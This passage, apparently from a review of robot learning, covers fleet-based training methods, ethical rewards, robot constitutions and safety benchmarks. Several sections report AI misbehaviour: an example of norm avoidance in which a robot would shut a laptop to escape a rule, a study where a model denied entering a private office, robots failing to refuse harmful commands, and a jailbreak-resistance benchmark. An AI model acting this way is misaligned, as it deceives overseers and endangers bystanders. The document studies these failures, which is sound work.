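Amin and colleagues measured the success rate and throughput, the number of successful runs per hour. Practice more than doubled throughput on espresso and varied laundry and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the results of the policy fine-tuned on demonstrations. The final policies succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry, where the researchers tested one of the hardest items, a button-up shirt. Throughput on T-shirts and shorts rose by 50% over two rounds. Throughput on boxes fell after the first round and doubled in the second, so a single round is not enough to judge the method. The robots made espresso for 13 hours without a break and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

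To test whether practice mattered, the researchers trained one model on only demonstrations and takeovers, leaving out the robots' own runs. It did worse than the full method on T-shirts and shorts. But they report collecting no takeovers during practice on this task, so the comparison may show little more than that practice improves on demonstrations. They found that the relative value of takeovers and practice varied by task, and using both generally worked best.

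The last experiment tested whether RECAP could remove one fault. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt laid flat in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it incorrectly, and a run counted as a success only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 runs, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues present this as learning purely from the robot's own practice. However, the appendix to the 2025 version of *π*0.6* lists 658 runs with corrections among the data collected for this experiment, so the result is stronger evidence that RECAP can remove a fault than that it can do so without corrections.

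### Learning while the fleet works

RECAP collects a batch of experience, retrains the policy, and then sends the robots out again. *SOP* (Scalable Online Post-training, 2026) describes a system in which robots keep sending in experience while a central computer updates their shared policy. The system can run different learning methods, including RECAP and HG-DAgger, which trains a policy to imitate what people do when they take over from the robot. Within hours, it substantially improved a single policy that folded cloth, assembled boxes and restocked groceries, and performance rose almost in proportion to the number of robots.

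Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built on that system in *Learning while Deploying* (LWD), training one policy on 16 two-armed robots from the Chinese company AgiBot. Four robots shared four grocery tasks, such as restocking a freezer and putting misplaced items back. The other twelve worked on four longer tasks, three robots to each: brewing Gongfu tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. The longer tasks usually took three to five minutes.

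All the robots send their data to one shared store. Before deployment, it held 652.5 hours of recordings, about half of them demonstrations. Another 128 hours came from earlier policies, including their failures, and 188 hours came from operators who deliberately explored ways the task could go wrong. Deployment added about 60 robot-hours in four hours of real time. Training uses the old and new data equally, and the robots are sent an updated policy every 50 training steps. The update typically reaches a robot in 38 seconds, which leaves little time to test it before release.

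AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), a less technical account, explains why the company keeps recordings of failures. Many fleet systems keep only the good examples and copy them. AGIBOT's method, LWD, also tries to learn from partial progress, recoveries and mistakes, since a poor grip may spoil a pot of tea several minutes later.

LWD's reward is 1 for a successful run and 0 for anything else. To work out which movements deserve the credit, the system trains two models together. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected total reward after movement a. The value model predicts how the critic's scores are spread across the movements that the data store contains for that situation, again using 201 bins. The critic learns to match this target:

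target = reward now + γᴴ · (the τ-quantile of the value model's prediction for the next situation)

H is the number of steps in a movement, and the τ-quantile is the lowest score such that at least a fraction τ of the recorded movements score at or below it. Suppose six out of ten recorded ways of gripping a teapot score 0.2 and the other four score 0.9. The average is 0.48, but the quantile at τ = 0.86 is 0.9. With the quantile, the learner bases its estimate of the situation on what a good grip can achieve, even when most recorded grips score low.

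LWD lowers τ when the value model's prediction is spread over many bins, which makes its estimates more cautious where they are less certain. It also uses a lower τ before deployment than during it. With Wang and colleagues' settings, and ignoring their limits on τ, the teapot example would give a τ of about 0.56 before deployment and 0.86 during it, so the same situation would be valued at 0.2 at first and 0.9 later. This part of the design seems to matter, because the average score on the long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when the researchers replaced it with a standard method that predicts a single number.

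The policy update aims for

π(a) is proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

which has the same form as the best policy in the derivation of DPO. The difficulty is that these VLAs produce a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in several stages. The critic can indicate how to change the finished movement to improve its score, but tracing that change back through every stage is slow and unstable. LWD uses a technique called adjoint matching to turn it into a separate, simpler target for each stage. During deployment, only the part of the model that produces movements changes, so the robot keeps its knowledge of images and language.

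LWD's final policy averaged 0.95 across the eight tasks, compared with 0.76 for training on demonstrations and 0.85 each for RECAP and HG-DAgger. This average combines two kinds of score, so it isn't a success rate. On the grocery tasks, the score is the share of successful runs, which was about 99%. On the long tasks, trained raters gave each step 1 point, half a point if it was slightly flawed or needed one retry, or 0 if it failed. LWD averaged 0.91 on these tasks and RECAP 0.77. In a six-step task, 0.91 means losing about half a point per run, for example through one flawed step in every run or one failed step in every other run. Wang and colleagues had to adapt RECAP, which normally trains a separate policy for each task, so the gap between the two methods is only rough evidence.

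### A fleet that copies its own successes

Collective Experience Learning, published in October 2026, reduces people's role further. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, describes fleets of up to 96 robots that improve without new demonstrations or takeovers. People still reset the objects, watch for danger and mark each run as a success or failure.

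The learning method has no value function:

1. Successful runs go into a shared store.
2. When a run fails, the system takes the three seconds that ended just before the run did.
3. It searches the successful runs for stretches with similar camera images and joint positions, and picks the ten closest.
4. It extends each stretch by a second at both ends and makes the policy more likely to train on it.
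5. The policy copies the successful movements and goes back to the robots.

The method uses failed movements only to decide which successful ones the policy trains on more often. It never trains on the failures, even as examples to avoid. Each movement in the store starts with a priority of 0.5. Every search multiplies all the priorities by 0.88, then raises the priority of each match by as much as 1. After one search, a fully matched movement has a priority of 1.44 and an unmatched one has 0.44, so the policy is about three times as likely to train on the first.

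On five tasks, this raised the average success rate from 81.0% to 97.3%, in tests on two robots that had not taken part in the training. In a fleet of 16 robots that packed phones into boxes, this stage of training raised the success rate from 79.2% to 86.7% with the search. Without the search, the robots simply copied their own successes, and the rate fell from 79.2% to 64.2%.

Fleet size also made a large difference. Success at packing phones rose from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with 96. With eight robots, the policy got worse at both packing phones and assembling a stool. The researchers suggest that small fleets don't collect enough varied successes to match their failures. But each robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of more robots from that of more runs. Only one task used all 96 robots.

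Across the largest fleet, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots kept working, and the robots lost only 1.3% of their time to faults. If every update had waited for the slowest robot, the fleet would have collected a third as many runs.

### How much correction is still needed

The three methods treat human takeovers differently. RECAP trains the robot to copy the person's actions. LWD stores the takeover like any other data and scores it by how the run ended, so a clumsy takeover gets no special credit. After its initial training, Collective Experience Learning doesn't use takeovers.

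The main argument for doing without human takeovers is that people can't keep up. When the Tsinghua and AgiBot team trained fleets on takeovers, adding robots helped at first, but performance then levelled off on two tasks and declined on a third. The team suggests that operators had too many robots to watch. Operators may also have little left to teach. Six people controlling the robots remotely succeeded about 81% of the time on the same tasks, well below the final policies' success rate. Physical Intelligence's operators also found its T-shirt policy hard to correct as it approached their speed.

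Much of the improvement came from training on takeovers, before Collective Experience Learning began. Demonstrations alone produced an average success rate of 36.3%. Training on takeovers raised it to 81.0%, and the fleet's own experience added the last 16 percentage points. The researchers started every fleet from a policy that had already learned from takeovers, so nobody knows how well the method would work from demonstrations alone. The method can only copy movements that some robot has made in a successful run. If no robot ever gets the plug into the socket, a person can take over and plug it in to supply the missing example.

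The team's comparison with RECAP is inconclusive. RECAP scored 75.0% at packing phones, against 98.3% for the team's method. But this version of RECAP lacked its usual pretraining and had only one round of training, which added 458 new runs to the earlier takeover data, while the 96 robots completed 9,834 runs in a day. The best interpretation of the evidence is that corrections help most while a robot is still bad at a task, and that practice helps more once the robot succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts.

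That conclusion applies only to whether the robot finishes the task. People also take over for other reasons, and a method that discards takeovers loses any information about those reasons.

### What a success label values

In all three methods, the only human judgement on an unassisted run is whether it succeeded. At Physical Intelligence, raters assess several qualities, such as how neat a fold is and where the robot put it, and the system merges their answers into one label. The laundry experiments show how much depends on the wording. The ordinary criterion in the 2025 version of *π*0.6* asks for an item folded and stacked in the corner of the table within 200 seconds, and doesn't mention the collar. The strict one requires the collar to face up. Here are two invented runs under each criterion, if a failed run scores −1:

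| Run | Ordinary criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Collar down, 100 seconds | Success, −0.50 | Failure, −1 |
| Collar up, 150 seconds | Success, −0.75 | Success, −0.75 |

The ordinary criterion ranks the run with the collar down higher because it was faster, while the strict one ranks it lower, though the robot's movements are the same. *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses a third criterion, which required its robots to carry out five steps in a fixed order and finish by smoothing the shirt. A perfect fold by another method would fail. None of the three criteria includes how the shirt's owner likes it folded.

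The criteria for a successful run cover only the kinds of damage that somebody anticipated. A run fails if the robot spills coffee while making espresso, moves the vase more than two centimetres while arranging flowers, or pokes the table while assembling a stool. No criterion covers whether the robot startled someone, reached across a person's plate or filmed a letter lying on the table. Filming the letter matters more in a fleet, because LWD's robots upload complete recordings, and a home robot that did the same would send footage of the letter to the company's servers. Wang and colleagues say that their method does not explicitly model safety.

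A robot can lose points for considerate behaviour that nobody scores, because the behaviour takes time. If the coffee robot waits for a second while a child walks past, it makes no progress and its advantage for that second is −0.05, so RECAP would probably label the pause as negative. LWD has no explicit penalty for time, but its discount factor has a similar effect. At 30 steps per second, a success after three minutes is worth 0.58 at the start of the run, and a success after four minutes is worth only 0.49. In three of the five tasks used to test Collective Experience Learning, a robot failed if it made no progress for more than eight seconds, even when it had a considerate reason to wait.

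RECAP offers one way around this, because it labels a person's movements during a takeover as positive regardless of the value function's estimate. If an owner takes the controls and steers the cup around the laptop, the run gets slower, and the value function might well score the detour as a mistake, but the policy still learns to copy it. The rule seems a crude way to teach skill, because operators are often clumsy, but it lets people teach the robot values that the success label leaves out. LWD would score the same detour by whether and when the coffee arrived. In Collective Experience Learning, the owner could only mark the run as a failure, and the robot would have to find the detour by itself.

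Developers could also use the label to teach consideration, for instance by failing any run in which the robot comes within half a metre of a person. The collar experiment suggests that a robot can learn a new requirement in about 1,200 runs. But the label wouldn't make the rule absolute. If a fast route scores −0.5 when it keeps the rule but breaks it one time in ten, its average score is −0.55, which is still better than the −0.6 of a slower route that never breaks it. A larger penalty for failure would change that, but would apply equally to a badly folded sock, because the label doesn't record why a run failed.

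A collar is also much easier for a robot to learn about than a bystander. The collar is in front of the cameras in every run. Physical Intelligence's test robots had one camera between their arms and one on each wrist, so they may never see a person standing behind them. And a robot that learned to keep its distance only through practice would first have to come too close to people many times.

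## Ethical judgements and written rules as training signals

Researchers have tried to build judgements such as "it was wrong to risk the guest's laptop" into robots, both by training on them and by writing them down as rules. A success label can't record this kind of objection.

### Can preferences stand in for ethics?

Ethical feedback is a judgement of right and wrong rather than of taste, but "don't do that" could express either. It helps to ask what would make the person withdraw the objection. For example, an owner who objects to a robot carrying drinks over a guest's head may simply dislike it, and would withdraw the objection on ceasing to mind. If the owner objects because the guest never agreed to the risk, only the guest's permission would settle it, even if the owner's tastes changed.

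In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences, by which he meant everything a person might care about, including other people's welfare. In this sense, an owner who cares about guests already prefers the detour, and a good enough reward model would learn that. The approach is practical because engineers don't have to decide which moral theory is true and already have methods for learning from comparisons. It also avoids imposing the manufacturer's morals on the household.

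Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that people don't maximize a fixed reward function with a little noise, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. People often work out a preference on the spot, from their values and the reasons that apply to the case, so their choices about the owner's laptop may not predict their choices about the guest's very well. A ranking also discards the content of a value, since "careless" and "disrespectful" describe different faults but both become a lower score.

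Their other main objection is that some values don't fit on one scale. Suppose an owner can't say whether a fast robot with a camera is better or worse than a slow one without. If the two were exactly equal, making the fast robot a second faster would make it the better one. Usually it doesn't, so the owner doesn't regard them as equal either. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or ranked.

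Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold an AI system to standards that suit its social role and that the people affected could agree on, though agreement is hard to reach when their values conflict. For example, a good household helper wouldn't risk a guest's property just because the employer was in a hurry.

Defenders of preferences can use an older reply from the economist John Harsanyi. In 1977 he distinguished the preferences people show from the ones they would have if they were well informed, careful and calm, and argued that only the second kind should count. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as envy and sadism. Counting only informed preferences deals with the hurried owner, who might well choose the detour on reflection. But deciding which preferences are antisocial is a moral judgement, so preferences haven't replaced ethics.

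I find a more modest defence of preference methods hard to dismiss.

Preferences can be evidence about morality even if morality doesn't consist of preferences. A rater can answer "which run treated the guest better?" as easily as "which run do you like?", and the Bradley-Terry formula works for both. The dispute is then about how the question is worded and who answers it, rather than about the formula. Changing the question doesn't help with values that are hard to put on a common scale, though, because the reward model still gives every run a single number.

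### When a reward-trained robot behaves morally

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask what it would take for a reward-trained agent's behaviour to count as moral. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how moral, legal, prudential and other standards are built. One of its basic distinctions is between verdicts and reasons. In a stock example, you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and come across a drowning child. The verdict is that saving the child is right overall, but your promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which explains why you owe your friend an apology.

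An action can be more or less good, but "right" and "wrong" don't come in degrees. A reward is a number, so Knoks and Slavkovik argue that it can represent how good an action is but not whether it is right. Rightness depends instead on the best policy. An action is right by the reward function's standard if that policy includes it. The coffee robot loses points for every second of the detour, but the detour is still right if the best policy includes it.

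To speak of *moral* behaviour, then, designers need a reward function that represents morality, separate from the one for the task. If the robot is rewarded only for quick deliveries, the system has no standard for judging the detour except efficiency.

Having such a function isn't enough, as Knoks and Slavkovik show with a deliberately absurd example from Abel and colleagues. An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them, but it can ask a companion. Baking earns 1 point if baking is the ethical act, killing earns 3 if killing is, and the wrong act earns nothing. If the two cases are equally likely, the average reward is 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once, and 2 for asking first. The agent therefore asks, which seems sensible, but the model also implies that killing three people is morally best whenever the companion says it is ethical.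 Nothing in the model can reveal this mistake, because the reward function is its only moral standard.

Knoks and Slavkovik also worry that adding up different kinds of reasons, such as promises and harms, into one number hides what those reasons were. An agent trained this way can't justify what it did beyond saying that it maximized the reward. They therefore favour methods that can explain an overall verdict by the reasons behind it.

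### Learning from moral judgements

*Alfie* (Turan, Schramowski and colleagues, 2020) presented an early robot that collected moral judgements, a talking head also called Alfie. People asked it questions of the form "Should I…?" or "Is it okay to…?" A language model turned each question into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a program computed a moral score between −1 and 1 from the question's similarity to other sentences. Alfie answered no below −0.1, answered yes above 0.1, and was undecided in between. The underlying method could tell "killing time" from "killing humans".

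Alfie sometimes asked whether the person agreed and stored the answer so that the researchers could retrain the scoring model. Their short paper doesn't report the results of any retraining. Alfie judged only sentences, so someone had to put the situation into words first, and it didn't act on the scores.

MORAL, a method that Peschl and colleagues published in 2022, uses judgements to train behaviour. It first learns a separate reward function from each of several sets of demonstrations. One set might come from people who deliver coffee quickly and another from people who keep clear of other people's belongings. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of these functions, and the system starts with a probability distribution over the weights. During training, someone judges which of two trajectories is better, and the system updates the distribution with Bayes' rule. It chooses which trajectories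 to compare much as the active methods for ordinary preferences do. Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in small grid worlds where a program supplied the answers. The tests show that it can recover a given balance between aims, but they did not examine whether people can state one reliably.

### Adding an ethical reward to the task reward

Once a system has an ethical score, the obvious way to use it is to add it to the task reward. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes an earlier framework of this type called AJAR. Judging agents assess whether the learner acted well by some moral value, and the system turns their verdict into a number and combines it with the reward for the task. In the simplest version,

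total = task reward + w · ethical score

where the designers choose the weight w.

The coffee robot still loses half a point per second, and its ethical score is −1 if it crosses the guest's laptop and 0 otherwise. The route over the laptop takes 10 seconds and the detour takes 14.

| Weight w | Over the laptop | Detour | Route with the higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −7 | Over the laptop |
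| 1 | −6 | −7 | Over the laptop |
| 3 | −8 | −7 | Detour |

With w = 1, the best policy still crosses the laptop every time, even though the robot has an ethical reward and the judge scores every crossing correctly. More training only makes the robot better at doing this. Crossing stops increasing the total reward when w exceeds 2, the value of the four seconds saved.

That threshold depends on the situation. If a chair blocks the usual detour and the way round now takes 20 seconds, the detour scores −10, and the robot goes back to crossing even at w = 3. A very large weight can make the robot too cautious. Suppose w is 1,000, the detour carries a 1% chance of passing over the laptop's edge, and leaving the coffee in the kitchen scores −12. The detour then scores −7 − 10 = −17 on average, so the robot never delivers the coffee.

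Designers can avoid choosing a weight by ranking the aims. Under this lexicographic rule, the robot compares routes by their violations first and considers time only to break ties. Applied strictly, the rule would accept an hour's delay to reduce a 1% risk to 0.99%. Practical versions therefore treat small differences as ties, which requires someone to choose a threshold.

### Combining fixed rules with learned norms

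Many norms aren't written down, so a robot has to learn them from how people behave, but engineers can't easily check what a neural network has learned. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats written and unwritten norms differently. Engineers write the safety and legal rules, which determine the actions the agent may take in each situation. If the policy chooses any other action, the system substitutes the closest permitted one. The social norms come from recordings of people, and the agent can break them but is penalized for it.

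The cost works through the agent's reputation, a number w between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the weight above). A violation lowers w at once, further for worse violations. With each step of good behaviour it recovers by

increase = α · (e^w − 1) + 0.001

so an agent that has fallen to 0 recovers very slowly at first. The system multiplies positive rewards by w and negative ones by 2 − w. An agent in complete disgrace earns nothing for reaching its goal and pays double for every step.

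Varys and colleagues illustrate this on a grid with a lawn that people avoid. The agent loses one point per step and gains 100 points for reaching the goal. The table gives the total discounted reward for three routes, depending on how many well-behaved steps the agent needs to restore a lost reputation.

| Steps to recover | Worst route over the lawn | Milder route over the lawn | Route around the lawn |
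|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

When forgiveness takes four steps, the ethically worst route earns the most reward, because the agent regains its reputation before it collects the 100 points. Staying off the lawn earns the most only when forgiveness takes nine steps. Designers no longer have to set a weight on ethics, but they still have to set α, and a value that restores reputation too quickly makes violations worthwhile again. HAVA's advantage is that this can happen only with social norms, since the agent can't break a written rule in exchange for reward.

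Where the rules and the recordings agree, Varys and colleagues call a policy aligned if its behaviour is statistically indistinguishable from the recordings. If the people in the recordings routinely cut across the lawn, a policy that did the same would count as aligned. The test measures conformity, so a policy that passes it behaves only as morally as the people in the recordings did.

Alcaraz's own pipeline, π-NoCCHIO, is named after Pinocchio, who learns by experience while Jiminy Cricket tells him right from wrong. It pairs an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with advisers that represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. Each adviser has a set of arguments about when a norm applies. One argument might be that a car mustn't stop on the road, another that this doesn't apply in an emergency, and a third that the supposed emergency is over. A reasoning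 program determines which arguments hold up against the others and whether the agent has broken a norm that was in force, and the agent receives the result as feedback.

Writing out these arguments by hand would take a long time, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data about past decisions. The design partly provides what Knoks and Slavkovik ask for, because people can inspect the arguments behind each verdict, though not the learner's reasons for choosing one route over another.

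Alcaraz also identifies a problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent arranges for a norm not to apply. Suppose the coffee robot must never carry drinks over an open laptop. It might learn to shut the guest's laptop first and then carry the cup over it. This breaks no rule, so a judge that checks only for violations would find nothing wrong.

### Constitutions for robots

A constitution is a list of behavioural rules in ordinary language that a model is given or trained to follow. In 2009, roboticists could still dismiss Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics because nobody knew how to program a rule written in English, but language models have since made this possible.

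Google DeepMind's AutoRT, which Ahn and colleagues described in 2024, was an early robot system with a constitution. It sent more than 20 robots around office buildings to collect training data. A language model proposed tasks for the objects each robot could see, then checked the tasks against the constitution's handwritten rules. Some rules adapted Asimov's laws, others ruled out tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects, and others reflected the robot's limits, such as having only one arm.

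Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, objected that nobody can write rules by hand for the huge number of rare situations in which something ordinary becomes dangerous. They called the goal semantic safety: avoiding harm that depends on what things mean in context, such as serving peanuts to someone allergic. Their method generates both rules and test questions from real material:

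1. Take an ordinary image from a robot's camera or a person's head-mounted camera.
2. Ask a vision-language model for a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child.
3. Have an image generator make the change.
4. Ask the vision-language model for several contexts, for instructions that would be desirable, neutral or undesirable in each, and for rules against the undesirable ones.
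5. Combine and summarize the rules into a constitution.

As a second source, the researchers turn hospital injury reports into written scenarios, such as a person slicing carrots without the guard on the slicer. Generating the scenes also avoids putting a child beside a real robot.

The same instruction can be fine in one role and alarming in another. Picking up a chainsaw to cut through a table leg suits a demolition robot but not a butler clearing the dinner table, so a flat rule against touching chainsaws would be wrong for the demolition robot. Sermanet and colleagues therefore added automatic amendment, in which a model considers altered versions of a situation and rewrites rules that don't work in them. An amended rule might forbid dangerous tools unless the task needs them and nobody is nearby. Amendments tended to make the rules more general, and they raised one generated constitution's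 agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%.

The best generated constitution achieved an alignment rate of 84.3%, meaning that the model's answer matched the human one on that share of questions. The rate was lower with handwritten constitutions and with no constitution. Because 84.3% was the highest of many results on the same questions, the winning constitution would probably do a little worse on new ones.

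The human answers come from votes on whether an instruction is undesirable. Sermanet and colleagues chose that word because it covers preferences as well as injuries, so the votes are not purely ethical feedback in the sense used here. The ASIMOV benchmark contains more than 2.9 million instructions but only 1,140 human labels, all in the test set. Of these, 188 concern moral dilemmas, most of them drawn from science fiction. The 84.3% is therefore better evidence about everyday hazards than about hard moral questions.

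A short, general constitution depends more on the model already being inclined to behave well, while a long, prescriptive one worked better when the researchers used an adversarial model. They don't recommend a single constitution for every robot, since laws and customs differ, and they see it as an advantage that people can read and edit the rules.

### What changes in the model

Sermanet and colleagues put their constitutions at the start of the prompt, the text the model receives before each question, and leave the model's weights unchanged. Deleting a rule removes its effect immediately, which makes rules easy to correct but also easy to lose by accident. The table compares the methods.

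| Method | What people provide | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alfie | Agreement or disagreement with an answer | The scoring model's weights, if the researchers retrain it |
| MORAL and AJAR | Demonstrations and comparisons, or a moral value to judge by | The policy's weights |
| HAVA | Written rules and recordings of behaviour | The policy's weights, plus a filter on its actions |
| π-NoCCHIO | Stakeholders' norms and arguments | The policy's weights, while the arguments stay outside and editable |
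| AutoRT | Handwritten rules | Only the prompt, though the rules also decided which runs became training data |
| ASIMOV constitutions | Images, injury reports and votes | Only the prompt |
| ASIMOV-2.0 post-training | Safety constraints and worked reasoning | The weights of the model that reasons, not of the one that moves |

In the original form of constitutional AI, developed for chatbots, a model uses the rules in a constitution to criticize and revise its answers, and the revisions become training data. A constitution can therefore change a model's weights, but the robot constitutions described here did so at most indirectly.

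*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), listed in the last row of the table, introduced a harder benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 written scenarios based on injury reports, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a physical limit. Five people labelled each written scenario and video, and the researchers discarded cases on which the labellers disagreed too much.

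The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show which tasks models found harder. In September 2025, the three leading models identified the likely type of injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. When asked how a proposed action would affect the risk, the best model scored 74%. Accuracy at recognizing risks was lower on videos than on text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. The image tasks were hardest. For example, a model might be told that its robot can't lift more than 20 kilograms and then be asked to point to the objects it could lift. Models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

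Jindal and colleagues then trained models on examples that included written reasoning about such limits, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The trained models satisfied the limits better than every leading model the team had tested. Unlike the gain from a constitution, this gain came from changing the models' weights, but the models still answered by pointing at an image.

### The 2026 results from Gemini Robotics

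Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2 on 30 July 2026. It plans a robot's task in steps and passes each step to a separate vision-language-action model, which moves the robot. According to Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, it made large gains in following physical safety constraints and in detecting people, and it stopped a humanoid when someone came near, then resumed once the area was clear. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, lists the figures:

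| Test | ER 1.6 (April 2026) | ER 2 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 97.9% | 95.9% | 91.4% |
| Detecting people within a metre | 51.1% | 93.0% | 77.1% | 83.4% |

The older robotics model did worse than the general-purpose models on both tests, so specializing in robotics had not made it more careful. ER 2 leads Opus 5 slightly in following instructions and substantially in detecting people.

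On the same day, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a test of the planner's decisions. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, writes that it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to the movement model, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. These decisions are closer to what a working robot faces than questions about a picture are. The launch posts give no ASIMOV-Agentic scores and refer readers to a separate safety technical report.

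In November, the company then released Gemini Robotics 2.5 and ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test of resistance to prompts designed to make a robot ignore its rules. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls the new model the company's most capable movement model. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a 99.5% resistance rate for Gemini 4 Argon.

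Despite the model's high scores, Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), rules out using it for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport. The company combines the model with physical and operational safeguards, such as hard limits on movement.

### From safe answers to safe movement

A robot has to notice for itself details that a written safety question would supply, such as the presence of a toddler and a knife. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on the same six everyday situations, both in writing and in control of a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office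 in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates aren't estimates of how often such failures would happen in a home. They do show that a model can score well on a written test and still behave dangerously in the same situation when it controls a robot.

Recognizing a hazard doesn't guarantee a refusal either. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a benchmark in which three models controlling real two-armed robots received five hazardous instructions. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six models four instructions from the same benchmark. Four of the models refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials, so refusal depends a good deal on the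 model and the request.

Timing is another gap. For ASIMOV-2.0's videos, a model has to identify the last moment at which someone could have prevented an injury, with no time limit. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) points out that this leaves out how long a real robot takes to see the danger and stop its motors. Utomo reports that ER 2's streaming service accepts one camera frame per second. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than a metre between frames, so even a planner that perfectly detects people within a metre of the arm could miss someone until they reached it.

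Even when a plan is sound, the movement model still has to carry it out. ER 2 scored 74.0% when directing a human operator who controlled a robot and 60.0% when directing a real robot's movement model. These scores measure task completion, not safety, but they suggest how much difference a capable person makes in carrying out a plan.

*LEASH* (2026) separates the two kinds of failure more clearly. In simulation, its safeguard for models that control robots lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate of harm from 11.23% to zero. With GPT-6 Luna, harm remained at 12.68%, partly because the robot moved unsteadily. Luna planned routes that kept a drink away from a laptop or keyboard, consistent with any of the constitutions above, but didn't complete those deliveries. In other runs, the robot knocked objects over and collided with people.

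## Whose feedback counts when people disagree or are not asked

The people a robot encounters have seldom helped train it. Anyone near a robot could give it feedback, but current training methods collect feedback mostly from owners, operators and paid raters.

| Person | Feedback they could give | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Comparisons, pushes, remarks and stops | Most research on home robots treats the owner as the teacher |
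| Operator | Takeovers and success labels | Fleets rely on operators for much of their human feedback |
| Paid rater | Ratings and comparisons of recordings | Common in driving, where raters work from video |
| Co-resident | The same as the owner | The system usually learns one reward function, as if the household were one person |
| Patient | Objections to pace, touch or timing | Designers often consult carers in advance, and sometimes patients too |
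| Passer-by | A stop, a complaint, a step backwards | Designers rarely collect it |

Suppose the coffee robot serves two residents, and its fast route runs along a shared hallway where a neighbour is walking. The fast route is worth 1 point more than a slower one to each resident, but 5 points less to the neighbour, who has to jump out of the way of a hot drink.

recorded total = 1 + 1 = +2

true total = 1 + 1 − 5 = −3

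A robot that learns only from the residents will take the fast route. More answers from them, however careful, would only make the +2 estimate more precise, because the neighbour's loss would still be missing. Someone has to remember to include that loss, but the designers don't need to know its exact size. Subtracting any estimate above 2 points reverses the choice, so a guess at half the true loss would be enough.

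### Combining answers that conflict

Asking the neighbour solves only part of the problem, because the result then depends on how the system combines the three answers.

| Rule | What it combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add or average the points | +1, +1 and −5 | Slow route |
| Put everyone on the same scale, then add | +1, +1 and −1 | Fast route |
| Majority vote | Two votes against one | Fast route |
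| Train one reward model on everyone's comparisons | A 73%, 73% and 0.7% chance of choosing the fast route | Almost a tie, at 49% to 51% |

The percentages in the last row come from the Bradley-Terry model. Developers who train on everyone's pooled comparisons are using a voting rule, perhaps without noticing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that such training amounts to the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

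Averaging gives the right answer here only because the points are given in the example. A real system has to infer them, and a Bradley-Terry model infers how much people care from how consistently they answer. A neighbour who answers while looking at a phone will seem to care less than a resident who concentrates. Putting everyone on the same scale removes that bias, but it also makes a burn count no more than a few seconds' delay. Designers could instead anchor the scales to an outcome that most people mind about equally, such as a minor burn. This would help, but people could still exaggerate to get their way.

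A vote between two routes gives people no reason to exaggerate and needs no common scale for comparing how much the outcome matters to each of them. But the neighbour loses 2–1 every day, however much each collision hurts. With three or more routes, majority preferences can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Defenders of voting can reply that societies protect minorities with rights that no majority can override, but that protection comes from the rights rather than from voting.

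A priority rule builds such rights into the robot. The robot might put a bystander's safety before any resident's convenience, and a patient's decisions about their own body before a carer's timetable. Someone still has to set the order, and it is often unclear who should come first. If a daughter buys a robot for her father and wants it to insist that he take his medication, she owns the robot but he is the one it pressures. Ranking people separately for each subject helps, since he could decide about his body and she about the subscription. A household could write this ranking into the robot's constitution, but it won't settle cases that fall under two subjects.

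### Weighing reasons

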